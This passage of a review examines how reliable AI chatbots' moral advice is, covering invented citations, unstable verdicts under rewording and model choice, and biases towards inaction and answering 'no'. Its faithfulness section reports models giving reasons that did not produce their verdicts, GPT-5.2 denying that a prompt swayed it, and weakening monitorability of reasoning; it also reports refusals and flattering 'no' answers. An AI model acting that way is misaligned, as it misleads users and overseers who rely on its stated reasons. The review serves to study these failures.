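These measurements are from 2026, but several of the models were already old by then. Neither this audit nor the test of Islamic law covers the flagship models of late 2026. The questions were also unusually hard, because 45 of the 100 mentioned something made up, such as a fictitious bracket system in a list of real ones. The rates would probably be lower in ordinary use.

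Allaf and Ozcan then graded the errors by what a clinician who believed them would do. Of the 500 answers, 89.8% contained a hallucination by the broad count, but only 13.0% contained one that could change a patient's treatment, such as an invented protocol. In 19.6%, the error could waste a clinician's time, for example on looking for an appliance that doesn't exist. The most common errors, in 84.0% of answers, made the advice harder to verify without changing it. (An answer could fall into more than one group.)

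The models also differed less on this measure. Overall rates ranged from 73% to 100%, but rates of treatment-changing errors ranged only from 10% to 16%, and the audit was too small to show a difference between any two models in those errors. Much of the overall ranking reflected how many citations each model gave. Llama 3.3 averaged 10.8 citations per answer, nearly half of them untraceable, while Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 3.0, about a sixth of them untraceable.

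The existence of the gap between 89.8% and 13.0% is more certain than its exact size. Allaf and Ozcan set the boundaries between the grades themselves, and when they tried other boundaries, the overall rate ranged from 2.1 to 7.9 times the rate of serious errors. Serious errors appeared in 26.7% of answers to questions with a made-up element and in 1.8% of other answers. Part of that difference arises because their coding rules could count an invented protocol only when the question already contained a fabrication.

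Their grades would also need changing before anyone used them on ethical advice. A fake citation in orthodontics usually doesn't change the treatment, but in ethics the cited authority is often the reason to act, so the invented section 4.2 should get the same grade as the invented treatment protocols.

### Reasons that did not produce the verdict

Even a reply with no false facts can give reasons that played no part in its verdict. Researchers call stated reasoning "faithful" when it reflects what produced the answer.

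Researchers can test whether a model relies on its written reasoning by interfering with that reasoning. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes experiments on Claude models in which researchers cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it. If a serious mistake doesn't change the answer, the model was probably not relying on that step. Another test is to put a hint in the prompt and see whether a model that uses it mentions it. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which reasoning models disclosed their use of a hint in only 1–20% of cases, and a 2026 study of 12 models with downloadable weights, whose faithfulness ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. Disclosure can also depend on the kind of hint. In a study of 445 logic puzzles that *Lie to Me* reviews, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

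A similar problem occurs in moral choices. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose, for example, between saving five young people and six old people. In some prompts, they added a sentence urging one choice, such as a statement of the user's preference. Some of these sentences backfired and moved the model towards the opposite choice. The researchers then asked GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2 whether anything in the prompt had tried to influence them and, if so, whether it had worked. In 78% of the trials from significant backfires, the model identified the sentence but replied that it had made no difference. Nearly all of these denials came from GPT-5.2. Backfires were much less common with DeepSeek, and on the life-saving questions it usually acknowledged the effect.

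Some of those denials were true. Suppose 50% of replies favor saving the young, and an added sentence raises that share to 70%. Most of the replies in that 70% would have favored the young anyway, so in those cases the sentence made no difference. But a reader can't tell from a single denial whether it is true.

Training does little to reward models for stating their reasons accurately. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* cites a 2026 study in which rewarding models only for correct final answers maintained their accuracy but reduced the faithfulness of their stated reasoning by 10–14 points. On moral questions, the reward often depends on raters' preferences, and raters can judge whether a rationale is appealing but can't see whether it produced the verdict.

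Preference training may therefore teach models to sound thoughtful. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) collected over 600 responses to six well-known dilemmas from 13 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o. A language model sorted the responses by the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment to following universal principles. It placed 86% of them in the top two stages, compared with only about 20% of people's reasoning. The pattern barely changed between dilemmas, and in some models the high-stage reasons did not fit the choice.

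Kasat and colleagues suggest that the models have learned the language of mature moral reasoning without its substance. The uniformity of the models' reasoning across dilemmas doesn't prove this, because a philosopher who applied the same principles to every dilemma would reason just as uniformly. But the smallest model, Ministral 8B, also wrote mostly in this style, so an impressive rationale is weak evidence of careful judgement.

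The text that many models generate before answering may be getting less informative about their reasoning, even if it seems a better guide than an explanation they give afterwards. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that help overseers catch misbehaviour are weakening in the models the institute tests before release. In the technical report behind that article, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they anticipated. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) offers part of the explanation: models with better pre-training can do more reasoning without writing it down. This research is mainly about supervising AI agents, so it doesn't measure how often models give unfaithful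 rationales in moral advice.

### What source checking and retrieval can catch

Checking sources works well for catching ones that are entirely made up. Allaf and Ozcan's software looked up citations in PubMed, a database of medical papers, and Crossref, a registry of publications. In 69 answers that contained citations, the software couldn't confirm any of them, so the researchers separately checked all 143 digital identifiers in those answers and found that none existed. A failed search is weaker evidence of invention when a citation has no identifier, because neither database reliably covers books, professional guidelines or smaller journals. Moral philosophers publish much of their work in books, and an employer's code of conduct is unlikely to be in either database.

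Checking a claim also requires a source to look up. *AI and Authenticity in Islamic Research* (2026) found that AI answers to religious questions were more likely to leave out a reference than to invent content outright. They used phrases such as "The Prophet said" or "Scholars have said" instead. Moral advice that says "most ethicists agree" would be just as hard to check.

A real source may not support the claim it is cited for, so someone still has to read it. *Through the looking glass*, an opinion paper on medical chatbots (Kozlakidis, Wootton and Mayrhofer, 2026), argues that experienced professionals may quickly catch obviously dangerous errors while subtler ones persist, and that users can't be expected to check every claim.

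Retrieval is meant to prevent these errors. Software searches a collection of documents and adds relevant passages to the prompt, so that the model does not rely only on its training. In older tests that Elmahjub and colleagues summarise, two legal research tools that use retrieval still hallucinated, Lexis+ AI in 17% of its answers and Westlaw's tool in 33%, compared with 43% for GPT-4. Roustan and Bastardot (2025), in *The Clinicians' Guide to Large Language Models*, warn that search plug-ins can make answers more reliable but do not guarantee that they contain no hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues point out that if a search finds nothing useful, the usual scoring still rewards a guess.

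If the manager pastes the whole code of conduct into the chat, the model is much more likely to report correctly that there is no section 4.2. But the code may say nothing about sick children. A search could then find philosophers who defend loyalty and others who defend impartial fairness, and the model could quote whichever suited the verdict it was going to give anyway. The manager wouldn't discover this by checking the quotations, because they would all be genuine.

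## How much does the answer change when the moral question stays the same?

Even if every source in the reply to the manager is genuine, the verdict could still depend on which day the manager asked or how the question ended. Researchers can't detect this from one reply, so they run invariance tests on many cases and count how often the verdict changes.

How often a model's verdict flips depends heavily on what researchers change. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) made several kinds of change to the same cases, so the effects are easier to compare. They collected 2,939 posts written in early 2025 on r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Four models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B) chose one of five verdicts for each post: the narrator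 is at fault, the other person is, everyone is, no one is, or the post gives too little information. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rewrote each post in 11 ways. Two people checked 100 of the rewrites and agreed that every one preserved the central conflict.

### Asking the same question again

Models sometimes change their verdict even when the wording stays the same. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran the original posts three times, GPT-4.1's verdict varied on 3.9% of them, Claude's on 6.2%, Qwen's on 9.8% and DeepSeek's on 13.4%. They call this the noise floor, since a flip rate no higher than this is weak evidence that a change of wording affected the verdict. They used a fairly low temperature of 0.4, and a higher setting would probably have produced more variation.

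Three runs can show that a model wavers but not by how much. For a random 200 posts, they therefore asked each model 15 times and calculated the normalized entropy of its verdicts:

NE = −(1 / log K) × Σ pₖ log pₖ

K is the number of possible verdicts, here five, and pₖ is the share of replies that gave verdict k. The score is 0 if every reply gives the same verdict and 1 if the replies are spread evenly over all five. Suppose 12 of the 15 replies clear the narrator and 3 blame him. The sum of pₖ log pₖ is then 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2, or about −0.50 in natural logarithms. Dividing 0.50 by log 5 (1.61) gives a score of 0.31. This may look low when one person in five gets the opposite answer, because the scale also covers replies scattered over all five verdicts.

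The models' average scores were well below that, from 0.043 for GPT-4.1 to 0.157 for DeepSeek. The differences in score between posts are more useful than the averages because they predict which verdicts will flip when the wording changes. The predicted flip rate under rewriting was 15–25% for posts where a model scored about 0.05, and 35–55% for posts where it scored 0.4.

Other researchers have also found that repetition alone causes fairly little change. In *Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines*, Oliver, Crawley and colleagues had six older models, including GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, rate the wrongness of 90 acts five times, in a different order each time. They measured stability with a correlation that would be 1 if a model's ratings were the same in every round and about 0 if they were noise. It ranged from 0.51 for Gemini to 0.77 for GPT-4. But for acts of disloyalty, Gemini's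 correlation was only 0.05, so its ratings of those acts in one round barely predicted its ratings in the next. An average over all kinds of wrongdoing would hide a weakness like this, which could matter in the manager's case because it is partly about loyalty to a colleague.

### Small edits and irrelevant details

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva next made trivial edits, such as removing one sentence, changing where a conversation took place, or adding that the weather was unusually warm. The verdict flipped in 7.5% of cases, which they conclude is largely within the noise.

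That is fair as an average, but it probably understates the effect on the steadier models. GPT-4.1 flipped 7.3% of the time, nearly twice its noise floor of 3.9%. The noise floor also overstates how often a single repeat of the unedited post would differ from the usual verdict, because it counts a post if any one of three runs differs, whereas the flip rate compares one new verdict with the most common of the original three. So trivial edits seem to change some verdicts, though not many.

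Irrelevant text with an emotional tone can have a larger effect. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, preceded each dilemma with a short passage describing something pleasant, such as a picnic, or unpleasant, such as a foul smell. On ambiguous dilemmas, the passages moved the probability that a model would choose a given action by 10 to 21 percentage points on average, depending on the model. On easy ones, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run, unpleasant passages lowered the probability that Llama 3.2 3B would choose the moral option by about 30 percentage points. Three of the four models were very small, with three or four billion weights; the other was GPT-4.1. A shift in probability also doesn't always change a model's usual answer, because a model that chooses an action 75% of the time instead of 95% still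 usually chooses it.

The order and labels of the options are another trivial difference that can change a model's answer. The reversals that *Minty's Week in AI* reported come from *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025), which tested models on dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare. Relabelling the options with letters almost entirely reversed the apparent preferences of Llama 2 7B, a model from 2023. It then nearly always chose (B) or gave no valid answer, so its apparent preferences about age and social status largely reflected which option was labelled (B).

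Later models do better on this test. In *ABHBench* (2026), a benchmark of moral decisions, most models showed no significant order effect, and all were steadier on moral choices than on others. The exceptions were OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o3-mini, which showed order effects in 9.6% and 8.9% of cases. Those models date from 2024 and 2025. So the claim that models choose by letter rather than by content is out of date for most large models, at least when they pick between two clearly described options.

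### Telling the story from another point of view

The verdict flipped much more often when van Nuenen and Sachdeva changed the story's point of view. One version was in the third person, so "he gave me his old gaming chair" became a sentence about "the main person" and "their partner". Another kept the narrator's "I" but removed the forum's vocabulary, so the post ended with "Am I at fault?" instead of "Am I the asshole?". The verdict flipped in 27.3% of the third-person versions and 21.3% of the first-person ones, or 24.3% overall. In 37.9% of the dilemmas, the verdict stayed the same after every trivial edit but flipped when the point of view changed.

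The first-person result is more surprising, because the narrator, the events and the other person all stayed the same. The forum's own phrase may steer a model toward the forum's usual responses, though the experiment can't confirm this. Some of the flips may also be reasonable. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva accept that a retelling can subtly change how deliberate an act seems or how close two people seem, even if reviewers agree that the conflict is the same. Rewriting in the third person also made the explanations more confident. A manager who described the expenses case as a story about someone else might therefore get a different, firmer answer.

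Verdicts flipped most often in cases without a clear culprit. Across all the rewrites, verdicts of "no one is at fault" flipped 54.0% of the time, compared with only 8.9% for verdicts against the other person. Most flips would matter to the person asking, since 58% changed whether the narrator was to blame.

Changing one sentence in a post can change a model's verdict. In one post, a man's girlfriend asks him to make her a cup of Earl Grey. He knows that caffeine makes her anxious, so he asks whether she is sure, and she feels judged. At first, three of the four models assigned no fault to anyone. After the researchers replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four assigned fault to him. The new sentence reveals something about his attitude, so this isn't a pure test of invariance, but it adds nothing about what he did.

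### Changing how the model has to answer

The largest differences in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study came from changing the instructions around the post. They gave the models 1,200 of the original and rewritten posts in three new formats. One put the explanation before the verdict, and another moved the same instructions into the system prompt. The third removed the instructions, and a second model sorted each free-form reply into one of the five verdicts. The table compares the flip rates, with the last three columns based on 100 unaltered posts.

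| Model | Noise floor | Trivial edits | Point of view | Explanation first | Instructions in system prompt | Free reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% | 21% | 39% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% | 13% | 11% | 53% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 27.0% | 27% | 19% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 30.2% | 30% | 21% | 69% |

Across the whole sample, the verdict stayed the same in all three new formats for only 35.7% of model-post pairs. This figure needs two qualifications.

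Much of the disagreement comes from the free replies. About 21% of them contained no verdict, which the other formats nearly ruled out. Free replies are also hard to classify. Two human annotators chose the same category for only 66.1% of a test set, although they agreed 88.7% of the time on whether the reply blamed the narrator. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva compared only the formats that required a verdict, 35.2% of the verdicts changed.

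The sample also had a larger share of hard cases than the forum does. It had equal numbers of the four main verdicts, whereas 55.6% of verdicts in the full set went against the other person, and those verdicts are the stable ones. Changing the format would probably flip fewer verdicts on an ordinary mix of posts, so the gap between changing the format and changing the story is smaller than it looks.

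Even so, the free replies are the closest to what people get from a chatbot, and they were much gentler. The models blamed the narrator in 9.2% of cases when given no instructions, compared with 38.2% when told to give a verdict first. A company that tested a chatbot with forced verdicts could therefore expect harsh replies from a product that mostly reassures people.

A refusal to answer can also look like a change of moral view. In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) repeated an experiment on the trolley problem, in which pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. The original prompt did not describe the scenario and read only "You know the Trolley Problem. Should I pull the lever?", with a request for a yes or no answer. GPT-4o answered yes 14% of the time. It answered yes 100% of the time when Himmelreich described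 the scenario in full, and 99% of the time when he asked whether pulling the lever was "morally permissible".

In response to the original prompt, 69% of GPT-4o's replies were refusals or gave no clear answer, and the rest were divided about equally between yes and no, so these figures don't show a reversal from no to yes. Himmelreich concludes that the phrase "Should I…?" triggered a safety response. The two questions also differ in meaning, because an act can be permissible without being what someone should do. But describing the problem in the prompt moved the rate from 14% to 100% by itself, even though the problem is famous and the description gave the model no new moral information.

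The 14% figure was itself unstable. Nine days earlier, in March 2026, Himmelreich had sent the identical prompt to the same dated version of GPT-4o a thousand times, and 30% of the replies were yes. The later test used only 100 replies, but chance would very rarely produce a gap that size. He suspects that OpenAI changed its safety filters or some other software around the model. The rate was steady within each session, so a researcher who repeated the question in only one session would not have noticed the problem.

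### "He should" and "he should not"

Giving a model both a proposal and its negation is a stricter test, because its view of an act shouldn't depend on which of the two it receives. Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, gave 16 models 14 dilemmas, each in four wordings, and the models had to agree or disagree. In one dilemma, a repairman can't afford an operation that might save his daughter from permanent disability, and he has just finished a job at a store that would be easy to rob. Two of the wordings were "He should rob the store" and "He should not rob the store". The other two were longer and mentioned the goal, and one of them said that he should not save his daughter if it means he must rob the store.

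Elkins and Chun counted disagreement with "should not" as endorsement of the act. They then defined the Negation Sensitivity Index (NSI) as the highest endorsement rate under any wording minus the lowest:

NSI = max(endorsement rate) − min(endorsement rate)

Four small models with downloadable weights, including Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 4B, endorsed the acts 24% of the time under "should" and 77% under "should not". The index for that pair is 0.77 − 0.24 = 0.53. Under the longer negative wording, they endorsed the acts 100% of the time, so the index over all four wordings is 1.00 − 0.24 = 0.76. The 0.76 figure isolates the effect of negation less well, because the longer wording also adds a goal and a condition.

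The small models agreed with "should" only 24% of the time and with "should not" only 23% of the time. Disagreeing with "should not" counts as endorsing the action, so their endorsement rate under that wording was 77%. That seems to reflect a habit of answering "disagree" more than a change of moral view about robbery.

Human coding supports the more cautious reading. Two trained annotators read 198 of the replies, drawn from all 16 models. Of the 102 that had been counted as endorsements, they found that 39 did not endorse the act when read in full, and most of those opposed it. By the annotators' labels, the swing is real but much smaller, with endorsement at 34% under "should", 26% under "should not" and 42% under the longer negative wording. A model that thought the act permissible but optional could also reject both short sentences without contradiction, but the annotators found that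 view in only one of the 198 replies.

In 26 of the 198 replies, or 13%, the model's reasoning contradicted its own verdict. A reviewer who read only the reasoning would have misunderstood the verdict. The rate was 32% among the small models and 3–5% among the commercial ones. The instructions required the models to give the verdict before the reasoning, and the sample contained extra negative wordings, so 13% is not an estimate of how often this happens in everyday advice.

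Commercial models varied widely on the index. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash scored lowest at 0.18, GPT-5.2 scored 0.37, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.42 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.71. Randomness in the replies doesn't explain the scores, because the measured sensitivity did not fall when Elkins and Chun set the temperature to zero on seven of the models.

### Does reasoning before answering help?

Reasoning reduces the effect of negation. Grok 4.1 scored 0.47 on the index without reasoning and 0.20 with it. Results on the trolley problem were similar. OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o3-mini answered yes in 86–100% of replies under all of Himmelreich's wordings.

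But the reasoning models were far less consistent on the footbridge version, in which the only way to save the five is to push someone off a bridge. The share of o3-mini's replies that endorsed pushing rose from 2% to 71% when Himmelreich described the scenario, mainly because the model stopped refusing to answer. GPT-4o, which doesn't reason first, never endorsed pushing under any wording. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested four reasoning models on their 1,200 posts and found a flip rate of 19.4%, not much lower than the rates for ordinary models when the format changed.

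Reasoning may help a model work out what a sentence means but do less to settle a close moral question. The written reasoning fits that explanation. When a model rechecked its conclusion or considered another interpretation in all three formats, its verdict stayed the same across formats only 37.9% of the time, compared with 76.2% when it did so in none of them. Different models tended to recheck the same posts, which suggests that hard cases cause both the rechecking and the instability, rather than the rechecking causing the instability.

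### A ranking that exists only on average

Even if each verdict were stable, the verdicts could still be inconsistent with one another. If one act is worse than a second, and the second is worse than a third, the first must be worse than the third. This property is called transitivity, and without it the acts cannot be ranked from worst to least bad.

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) illustrates circular moral rankings with a language model advising the military, which must choose between three targets. Striking target A would make civilians watch soldiers die, striking B would destroy an ally's tank, and striking C would ruin a religious site. If the model judged A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A, it could give a respectable reason for each judgement, but no target would be the least bad.

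To find out whether models do this, Wasson and colleagues paired short descriptions of seven kinds of wrong, such as physical harm, unfairness and disloyalty, and asked five models which was worse. The models were GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick, all with reasoning switched off. The researchers used six levels of severity and presented every pair in both orders, which produced 60 sets of choices across the five models. They read the probability each model gave to each option instead of collecting repeated answers.

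A single ranking fitted the choices in 60% of the sets under a weak test, which required the model to favour the higher-ranked wrong at least half the time. Only 13% of the sets passed when the required share was 90%. The choices in 22% of the sets could have come from a model that switches between several internally consistent rankings, as a person who saw merit in several moral outlooks might. GPT-5.2 did best, passing the weak test in 10 of its 12 sets.

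Presenting the two wrongs in the opposite order changed the ranking, or whether there was a ranking at all, in 26 of 30 comparisons (87%). This test is strict, because even two neighbours swapping places in a ranking of seven counts as a change. Some changes were much bigger. In one of Grok's sets, physical harm fell from the worst wrong to the second least bad.

Researchers often deal with order effects by averaging over them, but averaging can create a ranking that was never there. Suppose a model compares the three targets in two sets of choices, with these invented probabilities:

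| Judgement | First set | Second set | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is worse than B | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| B is worse than C | 70% | 40% | 55% |
| A is worse than C | 40% | 90% | 65% |

In the first set, the model favours A over B as the worse target, B over C, and C over A, so its preferences form a circle. In the second set, all three preferences are reversed. The averages still give a single ranking of A, B, C.

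Something similar happened with the real data. After averaging, four of the five models had a consistent ranking, with physical harm as the worst wrong and disloyalty as the least bad. Most people in earlier research ranked those two the same way, so the models appeared to share human-like priorities. Yet for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the model's own sets. Averages can show which way a model leans across many users, but they are a poor guide to the reply any one user will get.

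Telling a model which moral theory to follow doesn't guarantee consistency either. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) reports that several leading models gave inconsistent judgements across slightly different scenarios even when told to keep to one school of ethics. Small differences between scenarios can be morally relevant, so this is weaker evidence of inconsistency than answers that change when only the order does.

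### Asking a different model

The manager's verdict also depends on which chatbot the manager uses. On the Reddit posts, pairs of van Nuenen and Sachdeva's four models gave the same verdict 70.8% of the time on average. In Elkins and Chun's test, pairs of models agreed 73% of the time on "should" and 59% on "should not".

Models sometimes disagree even in medical ethics, which has established principles and a large professional literature. For *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models*, Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues (2026) wrote 60 short cases and asked five models to answer yes or no to the action proposed in each. The models were GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and the much smaller Llama 3 8B. Each model gave the same answer in all three runs on 85–100% of cases, while raw agreement between models was 79%.

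Some of that agreement would have happened by chance. The models answered "no" more often than "yes", and models answering independently in those proportions would agree about 54% of the time. Kappa measures how far agreement rose from that chance level toward 100%, and here it was 0.55, or a little over halfway.

At least one model disagreed with the others in 27 of the 59 cases that all five answered. In 13 of those, only Llama's answer differed. The four larger models disagreed among themselves in the other 14, about a quarter of the 59 cases. Llama was also one of the two most stable models, with identical answers in every run, so repeating a question to it would not have shown that its answer differed from the others.

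The median case was 18 words long, far less detail than a hospital ethics committee would have. More detail might make the models agree more by ruling out some interpretations, or agree less by giving them more to disagree about. Mitsuyama and colleagues did not define correct answers, so their figures show how much the advice a clinician receives would depend on the choice of model, but not which model to choose.

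### People change their minds too

A defender of chatbots could reply that people are inconsistent too. Shaw and colleagues based their experiment on research on people, some of which found that strangers were more helpful when they smelled cinnamon rolls and less helpful when they heard a lawnmower. Critics have challenged the validity of such experiments. Wasson and colleagues also note that people's moral judgements shift with the order of scenarios and the wording of questions. If the manager would otherwise ask a friend whose opinion depends on how the story begins, a chatbot that flips its answer 10 or 20% of the time may be no worse.

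That is a good reason not to demand perfect consistency from a model, but it doesn't show that models and people are equally unstable. Wasson and colleagues consider that comparison unsettled. The Reddit tests, for example, included no human judgments of the same rewrites.

People and models also differ in which details influence them most. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, compared 22 models with 132 people. The researchers added details that moral psychologists know to influence people, such as stating the benefits of breaking a rule, describing a victim's distress vividly, or replacing a stranger with a family member. People and nearly all the models became more willing to break the rule. Most models responded most to the stated benefits, whereas people responded least to those (about 8 points more willing) and most to the family tie (about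 12 points).

Many of these shifts are not mistakes, since plenty of moral views allow people to do more for their own child than for a stranger. But the shifts do make it less reassuring that people are inconsistent too, because someone who knows what sways a friend can't assume that the same things sway a chatbot. The exact order of the effects is uncertain because the human survey was small and covered only 20 scenarios.

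### What is known about newer models

Nearly all of this evidence comes from models that were no longer the latest by December 2026. The newest commercial models in the moral tests, such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, came out in late 2025. One kind of instability faded quickly between Llama 2 and its successors, so the older flip rates are not reliable estimates for current models.

The closest evidence on later models comes from the grading of scientific work, which also calls for judgement. *Into the Unknown* (2026) had two models grade the same research submissions four times. GPT-6 Astra gave the same overall grade every time to 86.5% of the submissions, and Claude Opus 5.5 to 57.7%. Claude was slightly more consistent on the individual criteria, but its few disagreements more often fell on criteria that decided the overall result. GPT-6 Astra's consistency was also partly due to its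 harsh grading, since it failed every submission at an early stage. Strong models can evidently still reach different overall judgements on the same work, but these figures can't tell us how often their moral advice would change.

### Rephrasing and comparing as checks

Anyone with a chatbot can use the same methods. The manager could ask again in a new chat, reword the question, or try another model.

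Asking the same question repeatedly is the easiest check. If a model recommends reporting in 70% of its replies, a user who asks in three separate chats will see disagreement 63% of the time (1 − 0.7³ − 0.3³), and one who asks in five will see it 83% of the time. If the split is 90 to 10, three chats will reveal it only 27% of the time. The chats need to be separate because in a continuing conversation each reply depends on the earlier ones. Repeating one wording also can't show whether another wording would change the verdict. In Himmelreich's test, a user who described the trolley problem fully would have received the same answer every time.

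The manager could cover some of that gap by rewording the question, either asking both "Should I report him?" and "Should I keep this to myself?" or telling the story from the colleague's side. Elkins and Chun suggest advisory software that would put each question both ways and flag any contradiction, but they have not tested it. *OMIT the Action* includes a related prompt that has the model give a tentative answer, state the strongest case for the opposite in one sentence, and then answer again. The user at least sees the opposing case, whatever the final answer.

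If the answers conflict, the manager learns that the model's verdict depends on the wording and that the case may be close. Agreement is weaker evidence, because a model can be consistently wrong. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a small model, Gemma 4 4B, to write better arguments about dilemmas from classic novels, using the model itself to judge which arguments were better. On ambiguous dilemmas, the share of verdicts that flipped with the order of the options fell from 14.3% to 6.6%. But the model's judgement didn't improve. It still sided with whoever was telling the story about as often as before (44.0%, from 45.3%), and its accuracy at identifying the moral of a fable fell slightly, from 56.5% to 53.4%. A developer could therefore train a model to pass the rewording check without improving its advice.

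Comparing models can catch a quirk that one model repeats consistently, as Llama did in the medical cases. But agreement between models is weaker evidence than agreement between independent advisers, because developers train their models on overlapping text with similar methods. If the models share a bias, comparing them won't reveal it. Models can also reach the same answer for different reasons. Mitsuyama and colleagues examined seven cases in which all five models had answered no, and found that the main justifications differed materially in two.

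All these checks also depend on what the user does when the answers disagree. A manager who gets "report him" from one chatbot and "talk to him first" from another could take the conflict as a reason to think harder or to ask someone who knows the company. But a manager who already wants to keep quiet can keep rephrasing the question until a chatbot recommends silence.

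## In which directions do the models' moral answers lean?

Rewording the question can show the manager that a verdict changes with the wording, but it won't reveal a bias that shifts every answer in the same direction.

### Why a lean does more harm than noise

Suppose a model rates, from 0 to 100, how strongly the manager should report the colleague, and suppose for the sake of argument that an ideal rating exists. The model's answers can miss it by a constant amount b, which is the lean, and by a random amount with standard deviation σ, which is the noise. If the manager averages n separate answers, the expected squared error is

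b² + σ²/n

In a single answer, a lean of 10 points and noise of 10 points cause equal error. Averaging 25 answers reduces the typical error from noise to 2 points (10/√25) but leaves the lean at 10. The manager who relied on that average would be more confident, even though the advice was no better.

The same thing happens across users. Suppose 10,000 managers with similar cases each ask a model once, and it gives 2,000 of them bad advice. If the errors are random, about 1,000 managers report a colleague they should have spared and about 1,000 stay silent when they should have spoken up, so the total number of reports is roughly right. If the model leans towards silence, all 2,000 stay silent when they should have spoken up, and companies hear of 2,000 fewer frauds than they should. Random errors still hurt individuals, such as colleagues who are wrongly reported, but they don't shift the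 behaviour of a whole population. A bias in a popular chatbot can affect far more people than a bias in a friend who gives advice, because the chatbot has hundreds of millions of users.

### Doing nothing, and answering "no"

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models' moral decisions and advice with people's choices in a series of experiments. The models were GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1, according to *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* (Dolan, 2025).

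Their first study used 22 dilemmas and a representative sample of 285 Americans. Nine of the dilemmas set self-interest against the common good, such as whether to save water in a drought, and the models chose the altruistic option in these more often than people did. The other 13 set the better outcome against a moral rule, as in cases of assisted suicide or whistleblowing. The models showed a stronger omission bias than people in these dilemmas and usually endorsed doing nothing, whether or not acting would have broken a rule.

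The second study, with 474 participants, replicated the omission bias and found a different one: most of the models leaned towards the answer "no", whichever action that favoured. People did not. These two leans are easy to confuse, because the answer "no" often means doing nothing. A dilemma that 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* uses to explain the research can separate them. You are on an important call and your roommate has a serious problem. In a second version, the call hasn't started and you are already sitting with your roommate. Each version can be asked in two ways, which gives four questions:

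| Question | An adviser who favours helping | One who favours doing nothing | One who favours "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the call: "Do you leave to help?" | Yes | No | No |
| On the call: "Do you stay on the call?" | No | Yes | No |
| With your roommate: "Do you leave to join the call?" | No | No | No |
| With your roommate: "Do you stay and help?" | Yes | Yes | No |

The adviser who favours doing nothing gives consistent advice within each version, but recommends abandoning the roommate in one and helping in the other. The adviser who favours "no" recommends staying on the call when asked the first question and leaving it when asked the second. If the manager's chatbot had this habit, it would answer "no" to both "Should I report him?" and "Should I keep this to myself?"

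The third study gave 491 people and four models everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit to test for the same kinds of lean. The models again favoured inaction and answering "no". 404 Media reports that people's choices differed by an average of 4.6 percentage points between the two wordings, while the models' gaps ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points. With a gap of 33.7 points, a model that recommends an action in 40% of replies to one wording would recommend it in about 74% of replies to the other.

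Some of the "no" answers in the everyday cases may have been flattery. The questions were worded "AITA for doing X?" and "AITA if I don't do X?" (AITA is the forum's abbreviation for "am I the asshole"). Answering "no" to both tells users that they are not at fault whatever they do.

The models' altruism also depended on whether helping others required action. When it did, the models chose to help about half the time, much as people did. When helping required only carrying on as before, such as staying in a job you hate that benefits many people, the models chose it 99.25% of the time on average, while people still chose it about half the time. Part of the models' apparent altruism may therefore be omission bias.

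In the last study, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. One had only been pre-trained, another had the usual chatbot fine-tuning, and the third, Centaur, had been fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. Only the chatbot version showed the two leans strongly. This is good evidence that pre-training alone doesn't produce them and that fine-tuning doesn't always produce them. But the comparison covers only one family of models, and it can't identify which of the several steps in chatbot fine-tuning was responsible. Maier blames the practice of training models to give answers that people rate highly.

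### Is the lean towards "no" still there?

The models that Cheung and colleagues tested were old by December 2026. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) ran 1.35 million trials of 20 dilemmas on ten newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and found that the bias towards "no" is a mixture of several effects.

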